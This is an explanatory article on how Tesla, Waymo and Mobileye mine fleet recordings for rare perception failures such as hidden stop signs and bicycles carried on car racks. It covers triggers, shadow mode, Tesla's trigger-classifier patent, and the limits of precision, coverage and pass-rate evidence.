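# How Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye Search Fleet Data for Rare Perception Failures

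## What is being searched for, and in whose cars

Companies that build automated driving systems collect recordings, detections and short summaries, called fleet data, from the vehicles that run their software. Engineers search this data for rare failures of perception, among other things. Perception is the software that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the road, its objects and its signs. Three companies have publicly described such searches: Tesla, which sells cars to private owners; Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company; and Mobileye, an Israeli firm that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers. Most of these descriptions come from talks and papers by the companies' own staff, which outsiders can only partly check.

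Suppose a car approaches a junction where a branch has grown across the stop sign, so that leaves cover the left half and most of the word. The car's camera records an image, which is a grid of colour values. A neural network, software that has learned from many labelled examples, processes the image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. If the box around this sign scores 0.4 and the engineers have set the system to discard everything below 0.5, the system leaves the sign out of its description of the road, which is a perception failure.

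Prediction software then estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A van is waiting on the side road, and the software probably forecasts that it will keep waiting, since a car with no stop sign in front of it normally has priority. Planning software then sets the car's own path and speed. With no stop sign in the description and no van expected to pull out, 30 miles an hour is a sensible output, and an engineer who checked the braking logic would find no fault in it.

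The sign need not vanish completely for this to matter. From 30 miles an hour, a car that starts to brake 30 metres before the line needs a deceleration of about 3 metres per second squared, an ordinary firm stop. If the leaves delay the detection until the car is 15 metres away, it needs 6, which is close to an emergency stop. (Some newer systems, Tesla's among them, train one large network to go from camera images to steering and braking, and there the line between perception, prediction and planning is harder to draw.)

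### Why rare failures need a search

Ordinary test driving finds common errors quickly but can miss rare ones. Suppose a type of scene occurs once in a million miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 80 years. A test programme of one million miles would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, if encounters are independent. A fleet that covers ten million miles a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

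There are so many kinds of rare scene that together they are common. Engineers call this the long tail. If a thousand kinds each occur once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every thousand miles on average, which is once a month for the driver above.

A car that passes through a scene also doesn't necessarily produce a usable recording of it. At an average of 30 miles an hour, ten million miles a day is about 333,000 hours of driving, or 38 years of continuous video. The ten encounters last a few seconds each, at unknown points in that video. No staff could watch it all, so software has to select the footage, using criteria that someone has to choose.

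### Known and unknown hazards

Much of the vocabulary for such failures comes from ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It covers systems that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. In the junction scene, the car drives past the sign even though the camera and computer work and the code runs as written.

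The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction in the system and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the system's weakness at telling signs from vehicles is a performance insufficiency. At the junction, the branch is the triggering condition and the network's poor record on half-covered signs is the performance insufficiency. There may be more than one triggering condition, such as the branch plus low sun, and harm requires something further, such as the van.

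ISO also includes weaknesses in the specification. Its example is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot handle it properly. Finding more pictures of half-covered stop signs in fleet data may well help a network that already has a "stop sign" label, but it doesn't help with a sign that has no label.

Either sort of weakness can be known or unknown at a given moment, and so can a scenario. *What Is SOTIF*, an explainer from the simulation-software company Ansys, describes the standard's four areas, which classify scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown. The priority is to discover the unknown unsafe scenarios so that they become known. "Known" means known to the developer, so the branch at the junction can count as unknown even if people who live nearby have complained about it for years.

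According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a publication of the automotive standards body ASAM, testing is finished when a developer has shown that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe ones. Developers can't test a scenario they haven't identified, but they can drive a long way and count the new hazardous scenarios they find. By a standard statistical rule, three million miles without finding one supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that such scenarios turn up less than about once in a million miles, provided that any that occurred would have been noticed.

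### Noticing, collecting and fixing

Company talks often present three achievements as one: discovering that the car has trouble with some object, collecting examples of it from the fleet, and teaching the network to recognize it. The evidence for the second is usually good, because the company can show thousands of images. Viewers can learn little from those images about how the problem was first discovered or whether it was fixed.

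Noticing means finding a failure that nobody had listed. Engineers cannot write a query for such a failure, so the alternative is to log symptoms. Towards AI, an online publication, summarises several that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave in a 2020 talk: a stop-sign detection that flickers, high uncertainty in the network's output, a sign detected only when the car is almost at it, and a disagreement between the map and the cameras. These can be logged without anyone having thought of branches beforehand, but the system must get something partly right or have a second source, such as a map, to compare with. If the network misses a sign in every frame on a road with no map, there is no flicker or late detection to log.

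Engineers start collecting recordings once they have identified a failure. They send the cars a trigger, a condition that makes a vehicle save or upload a recording, such as a rule that uploads ten seconds of video when a sign looks half covered. This is different from a "triggering condition", which in this example is the branch covering the sign. Electrek, an electric-car news site, reported that Tesla built a classifier from a few images of stop signs behind foliage and had customers' cars look for more. However many pictures the cars return, they are further examples of a failure the engineers already knew about.

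Two numbers describe how well such a search works. Suppose a fleet passes one million stop signs in a week, and foliage partly hides 1,000 of them. A trigger uploads 2,000 clips, and 600 of those show a hidden sign.

- Precision is the share of the returned clips that show what the engineers wanted: 600 out of 2,000, or 30 per cent.
- Coverage is the share of all the real cases that the search returned: 600 out of 1,000, or 60 per cent. Machine-learning papers call this "recall", a word with quite another meaning in the car industry.

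The trigger in this example fired wrongly on only 1,400 of 999,000 ordinary signs, about one in 700, but most of the uploads are still useless because ordinary signs are so much more common than hidden ones. Engineers can make the trigger stricter, which usually raises precision and lowers coverage. Towards AI describes the many false positives as a bottleneck for Tesla's labelling team, and reports that Karpathy admitted no method of dealing with them works perfectly.

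Precision is easy to measure, since somebody can look through the 2,000 clips and count the correct ones. Coverage is much harder to measure. We know there are 1,000 hidden signs only because the example is invented. In a real fleet nobody has counted them, and no one at the company could tell that the trigger had missed 400.

Showing that a failure has been fixed requires the same measurement before and after the change, on cases the network did not train on. An overall score will hardly move. If one sign in a thousand is hidden and the network misses half of those, fixing the problem completely improves the total by only 0.05 percentage points. *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (phucnsp, 2020), a set of personal notes on Tesla's methods, reports that Tesla split its stop-sign test set into categories such as heavy rain or snow, heavy occlusion and tilted signs, and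 tracked each one separately. This is the right sort of test for a known failure, but it covers only the categories somebody thought of, and a better score on stored images does not show that cars run fewer stop signs.

### Three kinds of fleet

How much of this a company can do depends a good deal on what leaves the vehicle.

Tesla's customer cars send selected clips. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) describes how the company had cars on the road find stop signs or likely stop signs and send back the data surrounding each encounter. Under this design, engineers can't later search for a scene that matched no trigger. To look for something new, they need a new trigger and have to wait for the fleet to drive past it again.

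The wait may be short, because the fleet is very large. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 9.7 million cumulative deliveries and 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance package that requires an attentive driver. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (Su Yang 苏扬, 2026), a report for Tencent's technology news desk, gives more than 10 million deliveries and 1.74 million subscriptions for the third quarter. Neither figure counts the cars that upload clips, because deliveries include cars since scrapped and subscriptions count customers. As a rough guide, though, 1.74 million cars each driven 12,000 miles a year would cover about 57 million miles a day, and would pass a scene that occurs once in a million miles about 57 times a day.

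Waymo has far fewer robotaxis than Tesla has customer cars, but they keep much richer logs. They carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and because Waymo runs the fleet itself, it can collect recordings at the depot instead of sending them over a customer's mobile connection. Unlike Tesla's engineers, Waymo's can search last year's drives for something they only thought of today, as long as Waymo has kept the recordings.

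Waymo was running a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September 2026 but does not disclose the exact size of its fleets, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. The best recent figure is roughly 4,000 cars, which Semafor attributed to people familiar with the company's plans and Stumpf repeated in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (InsideEVs, October 2026). If each car drove 200 miles a day (a guess, for scale), the fleet would encounter the once-in-a-million-miles scene about every 30 hours. Tesla's subscribers would encounter it about 70 times in the same period, though whether any of those encounters reached an engineer would depend on the trigger.

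Mobileye's system uses much less data per car. Vehicles from many manufacturers carry its cameras and chips, and some of them send short reports about the road to a mapping system called Road Experience Management, or REM. The company's undated page *Road Experience Management* gives a figure of about 10 kilobytes per kilometre for each car. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would send roughly 190 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of high-definition video. Software in the car filters the data and sends the cloud a summary rather than video. The page mentions "millions" of such cars but gives no exact figure or date, so it is a poor basis for comparing the fleet's size with Tesla's and Waymo's.

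Mobileye uses the reports to build a map, which it sends back to the cars. *Our REM™ HD Mapping Technology Isn't Just for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a driver in heavy rain or snow whose car's cameras cannot make out the lane markings. Other cars may have already reported where the lines are and how traffic moves between them, and the driver's car can use that information to warn of a drift out of the lane. But the compactness of the reports makes perception errors harder to find. Each report lists what one car's software detected, so a stop sign that the software missed is absent, and there is no picture for anyone to check. The omission can show up only when other cars have reported a sign at the same spot.

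## How Tesla noticed faulty detections, such as bicycles carried on cars

Perception software can also report too many objects. In April 2019, at an investor event called Autonomy Day, Andrej Karpathy showed a picture of a car with a bicycle on its rear rack. He said that when he joined Tesla, the object detector would report both a car and a bicycle in such a scene. He called this "kind of correct", because both objects exist. But the bicycle moves with the car, so detecting it separately didn't help the planning software, and his team wanted the detector to report a single car.

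The extra bicycle matters because prediction software treats it as a separate road user. Cyclists usually ride at 10 or 15 miles an hour, keep to the side and turn off where cars cannot, but a bicycle mounted on a car can be moving at 60 in the middle lane. Karpathy did not say how Tesla's cars reacted, but if the software predicted that the bicycle was about to slow down, the car behind it could well brake unnecessarily.

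Karpathy's team started with one image, or a few, and used a machine-learning tool to request similar-looking pictures from customers' cars. His slide showed six of the results, all of bicycles on the backs of cars. Annotators, who draw and name the boxes in training images, labelled the car and bicycle in each picture as one car. The team retrained the network on these examples, and Karpathy said the detector improved and the problem was more or less fixed.

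He gave no error rate from before or after the retraining. He was also vague about how the first picture turned up, but he spoke of stumbling on such a car, which suggests that a person found it without an automatic warning.

### What counts as a bicycle

Everyone agrees that a stop sign covered by a branch is still a stop sign, but the correct label for a bicycle carried on a car is less clear. The network had probably learned to detect these bicycles from annotators who followed instructions to draw a box around every car and every bicycle. To change this, Tesla had to decide that "bicycle" means a bicycle on the road, and that one on a rack is part of the car. The problem resembles the specification weaknesses in ISO 21448 more than it resembles poor perception.

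A rule that treats a carried bicycle as part of the car needs limits. Karpathy showed a truck carrying a truck carrying another truck, and mentioned cars carried on cars. A planner can probably treat the whole stack as one object. But if a bicycle falls off its rack, the car behind must detect it as a separate object immediately. Any older training images that show a carried bicycle in its own box would also need new labels, or the network would be trained on conflicting labels.

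The new rule could also cause the opposite error, in which the network merges a real cyclist riding close behind a car into that car. From a camera further back, this can look like a car carrying a bicycle, since in both cases the bicycle appears in front of the car's rear window and bumper.

A carried bicycle does look different from a ridden one. It has no rider, and a rack usually holds it sideways, so both wheels show, while a cyclist seen from behind is narrow. Its wheels also appear higher in the image. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, the car is 20 metres ahead, and the rack holds the wheels half a metre off the ground. The bottom of the carried bicycle then appears about 2.6 degrees below the horizon. For a cyclist riding behind the same car, 17 metres from the camera, the tyre meets the road 4.7 degrees below the horizon.

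Engineers can't directly instruct the network to use the wheels as a cue; they have to train it with labeled images. Karpathy illustrated this with a network trained mostly on straight highways, which drew a straight lane on a curved residential street. The only remedy was to label many more images of curves. If Tesla added thousands of images of bicycle racks but none of cyclists close behind cars, the network could learn that any bicycle overlapping the back of a car belongs to the car, because that rule is correct for every image of a rack.

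Then the car in front stops at a light, and the cyclist stops one metre behind it. A bicycle is about 1.8 metres long. If the planner has received only the car as an object and is set to stop three metres behind it, it leaves a gap of 20 centimetres behind the bicycle.

A hypothetical test shows why both errors need counting. It includes 1,000 cars carrying bicycles on racks and 1,000 cyclists riding close behind cars. The old network splits 900 of the cars with bicycles into two objects and merges 10 of the cyclists with the cars ahead. The retrained network splits 50 and merges 60. Total errors fall from 910 to 110, but merging a cyclist with a car, the error that can injure someone, becomes six times as common. Karpathy may well have had such figures, but he didn't present them.

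### The warning signals

People can't find every failure by chance, so Tesla also logged signs that the network might be wrong. In 2019 Karpathy named uncertainty in the network's output and intervention by the driver as two such signs. His 2020 talk added three more, each a comparison between the network's output and something else.

| Signal | What the software compares | Errors it cannot reveal |
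| --- | --- | --- |
| Flickering detection | The output for one video frame with the output for the frames around it | An object that the network misses, or misnames, in every frame |
| Uncertainty | The score for an object with a range that engineers regard as doubtful | A mistake with a high score, or an object with no detection to score |
| Late detection | The distance at which a sign first appears in the output with the usual distance for such signs | A sign that never appears in the output |
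| Map disagreement | The signs that the network reports with the signs on a stored map | An error about anything the map lacks, including everything that moves |
| Driver intervention | The driver's steering and braking with what the software was doing | An error that requires no action, or one that the driver makes as well |

Suppose a stop sign comes into view 90 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. The car reaches it in about 6.7 seconds, or about 240 frames at 36 frames a second. If the detection appears and disappears eight times in those frames, a flicker trigger saves the clip. A detection that starts only at 15 metres and then stays steady would set off the late-detection trigger. If the score stays between 0.4 and 0.6 throughout, an uncertainty trigger should respond.

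If the network misses the sign in all 240 frames, none of these triggers fires. Only a map, or a driver who notices the sign and brakes, can then reveal the error. If the road isn't mapped and the driver is looking at a phone, the car passes the sign without saving any data.

The signals also fire when nothing is wrong with the network. It may detect a sign late because the sign is round a bend, or only intermittently because lorries keep passing in front of it. A driver may take over to turn into a petrol station. Even when a driver intervenes after a mistake, someone has to work out whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault.

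Most of these signals would have been little help in finding the faulty detection of a bicycle on a rack. The network detected the bicycle persistently, and probably with a high score, because its training labels marked such bicycles. Maps don't show bicycles, and the driver behind has no reason to react to one on a rack. The most likely signal was a driver pressing the accelerator after the car slowed unnecessarily, and a person would then have had to watch the clip and guess the cause.

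Karpathy called this procedure the data engine and illustrated it with tunnels. Engineers label an initial set of images, train a network and put it in the cars. Triggers then send back clips in which the network draws lane lines badly inside tunnels. Engineers add the failed image to a test set to check later versions, and collect many more tunnel images from the fleet. Annotators label them, the team retrains and redeploys the network, and the cycle repeats.

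The cycle can start only after one of the comparisons in the table reveals the problem with tunnels or a person happens to notice it.

### Shadow mode and the cut-in detector

In shadow mode, a new network runs in customers' cars and records its outputs but doesn't control the vehicle. Karpathy's fullest example, also from 2019, was a network that predicts cut-ins, in which a car in a neighbouring lane moves into the Tesla's lane just ahead of it.

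Tesla's team collected video from the fleet of every occasion when a car crossed from a side lane into the centre one, instead of writing rules about indicators and sideways movement. Software then rewound each video and labelled the earlier frames automatically. For example, it labelled a frame from 1.3 seconds before the crossing "will cut in 1.3 seconds from now". Karpathy said the team could collect about half a million images this way.

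The team trained a network on them to predict cut-ins and deployed it in shadow mode. A few seconds after each prediction, the car could check what had happened. Karpathy showed a clip in which the network predicted a cut-in because a car on the right had drifted onto the lane line, but the car stayed in its own lane. The fleet sent false alarms like this one and cut-ins the network had missed back to Tesla, which added them to the training data. The team repeated this a few times until it was satisfied with the balance of false alarms and misses, which Karpathy did not specify, and then let the network affect the driving. Tesla had shipped a first version about three months before the talk.

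Shadow mode suits this task because later events reveal the correct answer. With the bicycle on the rack, nothing that happens three seconds later shows whether the detector should have reported one object or two. At most, the car gets a closer view in that time, which helps with a sign that was too small to read from far away.

The automatic labels also depend on perception. To record that a motorcycle has crossed the line, the car must detect both the motorcycle and the line. If it never detects the motorcycle, the log contains no crossing and the cut-in network predicts none. The prediction matches the log, so the car sends no clip to Tesla.

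A shadow network for perception therefore needs something else to compare its output with. In June 2021, at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, Karpathy described developing a network that detected objects and measured their distance and speed from cameras alone. Tesla had recently begun to ship cars without radar. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), the company ran the new network in shadow mode and compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers* (McLellan, 2021) describes the typical case as one where the driver braked and the software would not have.

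The older network is a convenient reference because it is already in the car, but it may make the same mistakes as the new one, since both may have learned from many of the same images. Suppose that among 100,000 objects the old network misses 5,000 and the new one misses 2,000. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss only about 100 of the same objects. If they instead missed 1,000 of the same objects, comparing them would not reveal half of the new network's misses.

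A disagreement between radar and the camera network doesn't show which one is wrong. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, lists false alarms from radar. A manhole cover could return a stronger signal than the car ahead and trigger emergency braking, and bridges caused needless slowdowns. If the camera network detected no obstacle at those places, it was right, and training it to match the radar would have taught it the radar's errors.

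### The 221 triggers of 2021

By then Tesla had more than 200 triggers, which took four months to develop, according to TechTalks. *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, puts the number at 221, all written by hand. The team put the network through seven rounds of shadow mode, data collection and retraining. If those rounds filled the four months, they averaged about two and a half weeks each.

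TechTalks gives four examples of triggers:

- two cameras report different things about the same scene;
- the camera and the radar disagree;
- the car enters or leaves a tunnel;
- another car has something on top of it.

The disagreement triggers can expose a mistake that nobody expected, as long as one camera or sensor is right. If both cameras miss a pedestrian, they agree, so the trigger doesn't fire. The camera-and-radar trigger also can't run in a car without radar, so Tesla was losing this way of finding mistakes as it removed radar from its new cars.

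The triggers for tunnels and loaded cars instead describe scenes that engineers already suspected of causing trouble, so a car that enters a tunnel may save a clip even if it detects everything correctly. The trigger for objects on top of cars suggests that Tesla still considered examples of carried loads worth collecting two years after the bicycle talk, although it may simply have wanted plenty of them for the new network, which had a harder task than the old one.

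An audience member asked whether software could write the triggers, and Karpathy doubted it. He said general triggers could exist but would not represent the network's actual errors well, and that the difficulty of tunnels was "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". Dynamically Typed raised the possibility that switched-off traffic lights on the back of a moving truck could be the 222nd trigger. That would be a sensible addition, but someone would have to see such a truck before adding it.

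The resulting data set contained one million ten-second videos with 6 billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes). The clips ran at 36 frames a second, according to Shapiro in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, a post by the company that supplied the processors. Each clip therefore has 360 moments and an average of 6,000 labelled objects, or about 17 per moment. The 6 billion almost certainly counts the same car again at every moment, so the number of different cars, people and signs is far smaller.

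One million ten-second clips make about 2,800 hours of driving. Tesla had more than a million cars on the road by then, and if each covered 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour, the fleet drove that many hours about every four minutes. At Autonomy Day, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that every mile driven trains the network. By this estimate, nearly all of the miles driven were missing from this data set, so its value depended on how well the triggers selected clips.

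Tesla labelled the clips mostly with software. These auto-labels can be better than the detections made in the car, because the labelling software runs on large computers, doesn't have to work in real time and can play a clip backwards. If a lorry throws up dust that hides the car ahead for a second, the software can find that car before and after the dust and work out where it was in between. The software could also check its labels against radar measurements, and people corrected the results, though Karpathy did not say how much work that took.

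Auto-labels can expose a kind of mistake that most warning signals don't catch. If the car's network misses a cyclist in every frame, the labelling software may still find her, because it uses a larger network and the whole clip. Comparing its labels with the car's detections then reveals the omission. But the labelling software processes only clips that a car has saved, so some other trigger must have fired during those ten seconds.

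The 2021 talk gave more evidence of improvement than the bicycle case did. Dynamically Typed reports that the camera-only network had higher precision and coverage than the older combination of cameras and radar. These are overall measures, so they could rise even if the network got worse at something rare. *Tesla Vision* describes one comparison in which the older system picked up a stationary object at 110 metres and the new one began to slow the car at 180. McLellan saw other examples in which the radar version failed and the new one behaved perfectly, but says they might be cherry-picked, since Karpathy was hardly going to show the reverse.

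Shapiro writes that the network runs through the recorded scenarios repeatedly until it makes no mistakes. If the network also trained on those scenarios, a perfect score would be little evidence of how well it handles scenes it hasn't seen.

The notes in *Tesla Vision* also give a crash rate for the older system, one crash per 5 million miles, but none for the new system. The new system had covered 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. If the old rate refers to driving on Autopilot, a system no better than the old one would have about a 70 per cent chance of covering 1.7 million miles without a crash, so even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence that the new system is safer.

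Tesla's software has changed a good deal since these talks. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said that a list of detected vehicles is an optional output of the single network that now drives Tesla's cars. Such a network can follow a car with a bicycle on its rack whether or not anyone has decided how to label the bicycle. He still described hand-written triggers and the comparison of predictions with what happened next, but he didn't say how many triggers Tesla now uses or how often they find a real error.

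## How Tesla asked its cars for images of hidden stop signs

In February 2020, at the machine-learning conference ScaledML, Karpathy described how Tesla searched for images of stop signs behind foliage, which its cars were poor at detecting. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, engineers recognised the problem partly because the detection boxes around such signs flickered.

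The engineers trained a small detector on Tesla's own computers, using images of half-covered signs from data the company already had. They sent the detector to customers' cars, which uploaded an image whenever the detector gave it a high score. It was too crude to use for driving, but it only had to collect a batch of images in which hidden signs were much more common than on the road, so that annotators could pick them out.

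Karpathy said the cars' response was noisy, and that "maybe 10%" of the images showed a hidden stop sign. If foliage hides one stop sign in 1,000, an annotator would still find about 100 hidden signs in 1,000 of these uploads, compared with one in 1,000 random pictures of stop signs. At three seconds a picture, one person would need about 170 hours to collect 20,000 images of hidden signs with the detector, and about eight years of full-time work without it.

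The search returned tens of thousands of new examples, which Tesla used to improve the network. According to phucnsp's notes on the talk, engineers also write "unit tests" as part of the data-engine cycle. These are images with known correct answers that the network has to get right. The engineers repeat the cycle, adding tests each time, until none fail. Quality-assurance staff must then approve the result before Tesla ships it.

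Karpathy said the pass rate in such a cycle had risen from 40 to 99 per cent "or something like that". He appears to have been describing the procedure in general, so this may not be the pass rate for hidden stop signs.

He also showed stop signs with a plate underneath that reads "except right turn", which means cars turning right don't have to stop. Tesla first has to create a label for the plate and tell annotators to use it. More pictures of stop signs alone would not help, because the network may already detect the sign perfectly.

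The dangerous error is also different here, because a network that reports a plate exempting right turns where there is none could send the car through a junction where it should have stopped. Overlooking a real plate only makes the car stop unnecessarily before a right turn. A search for examples therefore also needs pictures of other plates under stop signs, such as "all way", or the network might learn that any plate lets the car turn right without stopping.

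Tesla tried to make new searches easy to set up. According to phucnsp, labelling staff or product managers could set up a detector for a new object themselves, as long as it resembled a kind the software already handled. Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020) reports that only a few dozen people worked on the neural networks, alongside a "huge" labelling team. So few engineers could hardly have run a separate project for every odd sign.

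### The trigger classifier in Tesla's patent

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent, describes how such a detector can run in a car with almost no extra computation. The European Patent Office granted it to Tesla in May 2025, but Tesla's first filing was in September 2018, well before the ScaledML talk. The patent's examples include tyres on the road, tunnel exits, and bicycles on the backs of cars.

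The patent describes a design, but Tesla's cars may work differently. Electrek (2017) covered a post by someone who had examined Tesla's software and concluded that the company was already using its fleet to recognise and categorise obstacles and corner cases. That doesn't show how the cars chose their images, and neither does the patent's legal history. IP Author's *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, which tracks the parallel American application, shows that an examiner still rejected the claims after Tesla amended them in December 2025, mainly because the examiner found them obvious given two earlier patents.

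The design relies on work that the car's main network does anyway. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called features, to the next. The trigger classifier takes the list from one intermediate layer, for example the second to last. Call the image x and this list h(x). The classifier then computes a score:

s = w · h(x) + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means the car multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total. If the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the car saves the image for upload.

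To choose w and b, engineers collect perhaps 100 or 1,000 images that show the object, and others that don't. They run all the images through a copy of the car's network and adjust w and b until the images with the object score high and the others score low. With 1,024 features, the classifier is a list of 1,024 weights and one constant. Tesla can send it over a mobile connection without changing the software that drives the car, and the patent describes a fleet starting to collect pictures of cobbled roads within minutes.

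A toy version with two features shows how the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose one feature measures the amount of red in a patch of the image and the other measures the amount of leaf texture. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and b is −0.5.

| Scene | Red | Leaves | Score | Upload at 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign behind leaves | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Stop sign in the open | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | No |
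| Hedge | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | No |
| Red car beside a hedge | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Yes |

The red car scores higher than the hidden sign, so raising the threshold to 0.65 would lose the sign and keep the car. Real features rarely have such clear meanings, and a thousand of them offer many more ways to tell a sign from a car. But with 100 seed images and 1,024 weights, many sets of weights will fit the seed images perfectly. Only some will reject red cars, and training can't distinguish those from the rest unless the seed set includes red cars beside hedges.

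In the patent, a trigger can depend on other conditions as well as the score. It can be limited to certain roads, weather or times of day, for example to collect images of tunnels only at dawn and dusk. It can also be capped at a set rate, such as one capture every 30 minutes, and can wait until the car has been driving for 20 minutes.

The cap stops one overgrown street from filling the data set with near-identical pictures, but false alarms count towards it too. If a car uploads an image of a red hatchback beside a hedge at 8.00, it will send no image of the hidden stop sign it passes at 8.10. At 10 per cent precision, nine captures in ten are false alarms. The 20-minute wait would also exclude drivers who only make short trips, which are often on the residential streets where hedges grow over signs.

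The car may also store more classifiers than it can run at once. In the patent's example, it stores 50 to 100 and runs 20 or more, sometimes in rotation. If a car ran 30 out of 100 in equal turns, each would be active 30 per cent of the time and could catch at most about 30 per cent of the scenes it was meant for.

### What the features leave out

The classifier takes only h(x) as input, not the image, so it can't use any information that the main network has discarded by the layer that outputs h(x).

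If the main network produces the same list of features for two photographs of the same hedge, one with a stop sign behind it and one without, the classifier gives both the same score whatever the values of w and b. A larger seed set or a lower threshold would not separate them. In practice the two lists will probably differ slightly, but the classifier then has to pick out that small difference from all the other variation between hedges.

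This is a concern for hidden signs because the search is for images that the main network handles badly. Training tends to preserve whatever information helps the network give the right answer on its training images. If few of those images contained half-covered signs, training would have done little to preserve a sliver of red between leaves. A trigger classifier will therefore tend to work best on signs that the network almost detects. The flickering signs were a good target because an intermittent detection means that some trace of the sign reaches the later layers at least sometimes. A sign that the network misses in every frame may leave no trace to find.

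Engineers can try an earlier layer. In the patent's example, the network's second-to-last layer has 64 numbers and its final output has 32, so the earlier layer carries more information about the image. The patent suggests training classifiers on several layers and choosing the one that best balances accuracy against the amount of computation. Early layers keep more detail, but mostly as edges and patches of colour, and a single weighted sum of those can't easily detect an octagon behind a branch. The engineers would also measure accuracy only on validation images of hidden signs that somebody had already found.

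Another remedy in the patent uses location. Because the seed set is small, the classifier may recognise an object from one angle and miss it from another. When enough cars have reported an object at one place, the server can tell other cars nearby to upload their images, whatever score the classifier gives them. Suppose three cars report a hidden sign at a junction. The next hundred cars to pass then upload their images, including those in which the classifier missed the sign, perhaps because of rain or a taller hedge on their side of the road. The missed images are valuable because they are hard to classify. But the method needs a few detections at each junction first, so it doesn't help with a sign that the classifier has never detected.

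### How many hidden signs the search missed

If the cars upload 200,000 images and 10 per cent show a hidden stop sign, Tesla has 20,000 real cases, which is consistent with the "tens of thousands" in The Batch.

If the search had 50 per cent coverage, the cars passed 40,000 hidden signs and missed 20,000 of them. If it had 5 per cent coverage, they passed 400,000 and missed 380,000. Tesla's staff would receive the same 200,000 images in both cases, 20,000 of them showing hidden signs. Karpathy gave only the precision, which is 10 per cent either way and so can't show which of the two happened.

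The missed signs matter less if the cars missed them at random. A car may fail to upload a sign because it has already reached its cap, or because the owner never agreed to share recordings. According to Tesla's page on account data, the company receives camera recordings only if the owner has opted in, except for safety-critical events. Such misses are roughly random, so the 20,000 images would still be a fair sample of hidden signs, and a network trained on them should also improve on the signs the cars missed. But if the cars missed signs because h(x) contained no trace of them, the training set contains none of the most heavily covered signs.

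Uploading everything would capture the hidden signs but is impractical. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* gives the size of a fleet-learning video clip as several megabytes. At five megabytes each, 200,000 clips take up one terabyte, of which 900 gigabytes are false alarms. If foliage hides one stop sign in 1,000, saving a clip of every stop sign would take about 100 times as much storage to collect the same number of hidden signs.

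A small independent sample would be enough to estimate the trigger's coverage. Electrek suggested in 2020 that Tesla could set its owners a weekly challenge, such as using voice commands to report stop signs behind foliage, and reward them with free charging. The site proposed this as a way to get more data, but the reports could also be used to measure coverage. If owners reported 1,000 hidden signs and the trigger had fired on 500 of them, coverage would be around 50 per cent.

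Owners report only the signs they notice, so the estimate would probably be too high. A second trigger that uses the same features is a worse check, because both triggers would tend to miss the same signs.

A large fleet does better if a sign counts as found when any passing car uploads it. If each pass has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the chances are independent, 50 passes find the sign 92 per cent of the time. So a trigger that misses 95 per cent of encounters can still find nearly every sign on a busy road. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because all 50 cars run the same network and the leaves are in the same place. If the features don't register a sign at all, the fleet won't find it however many cars pass.

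### Why the pass rate may overstate the repair

In the patent, the images that cars return supply both the training set and the validation set, so the test leaves out any signs that the search missed. A pass rate of 99 per cent on that test therefore doesn't measure performance on those signs.

Suppose that after retraining, the network detects 99 per cent of the kind of hidden sign that the trigger finds and 50 per cent of the kind that it misses. The test contains only the first kind, so the measured detection rate is 99 per cent. If the first kind makes up half of all hidden signs, the true rate is 74.5 per cent. If it makes up 5 per cent, the true rate is about 52 per cent. In both cases, at least 98 per cent of the hidden signs that the network still misses are of the second kind.

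Repeated pictures of the same sign can also inflate the test score. Suppose the 20,000 images show only 2,000 different signs, ten of each, and engineers put a random tenth of the images in the test set. Almost every sign in the test set would also appear in the training set, so the network could score well by learning what those 2,000 junctions look like. Engineers can avoid this by putting all images of a junction in the same set. In the patent, cars send their location with each image, which could be used to group images by junction, but neither the patent nor phucnsp's notes mention splitting the data this way.

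Engineers also add new cases to the test in every round. A rise from 40 to 99 per cent therefore understates the progress if most of the new cases are difficult, and overstates it if most are easy. A fair comparison would run the old and new networks on one fixed set of images that neither had trained on.

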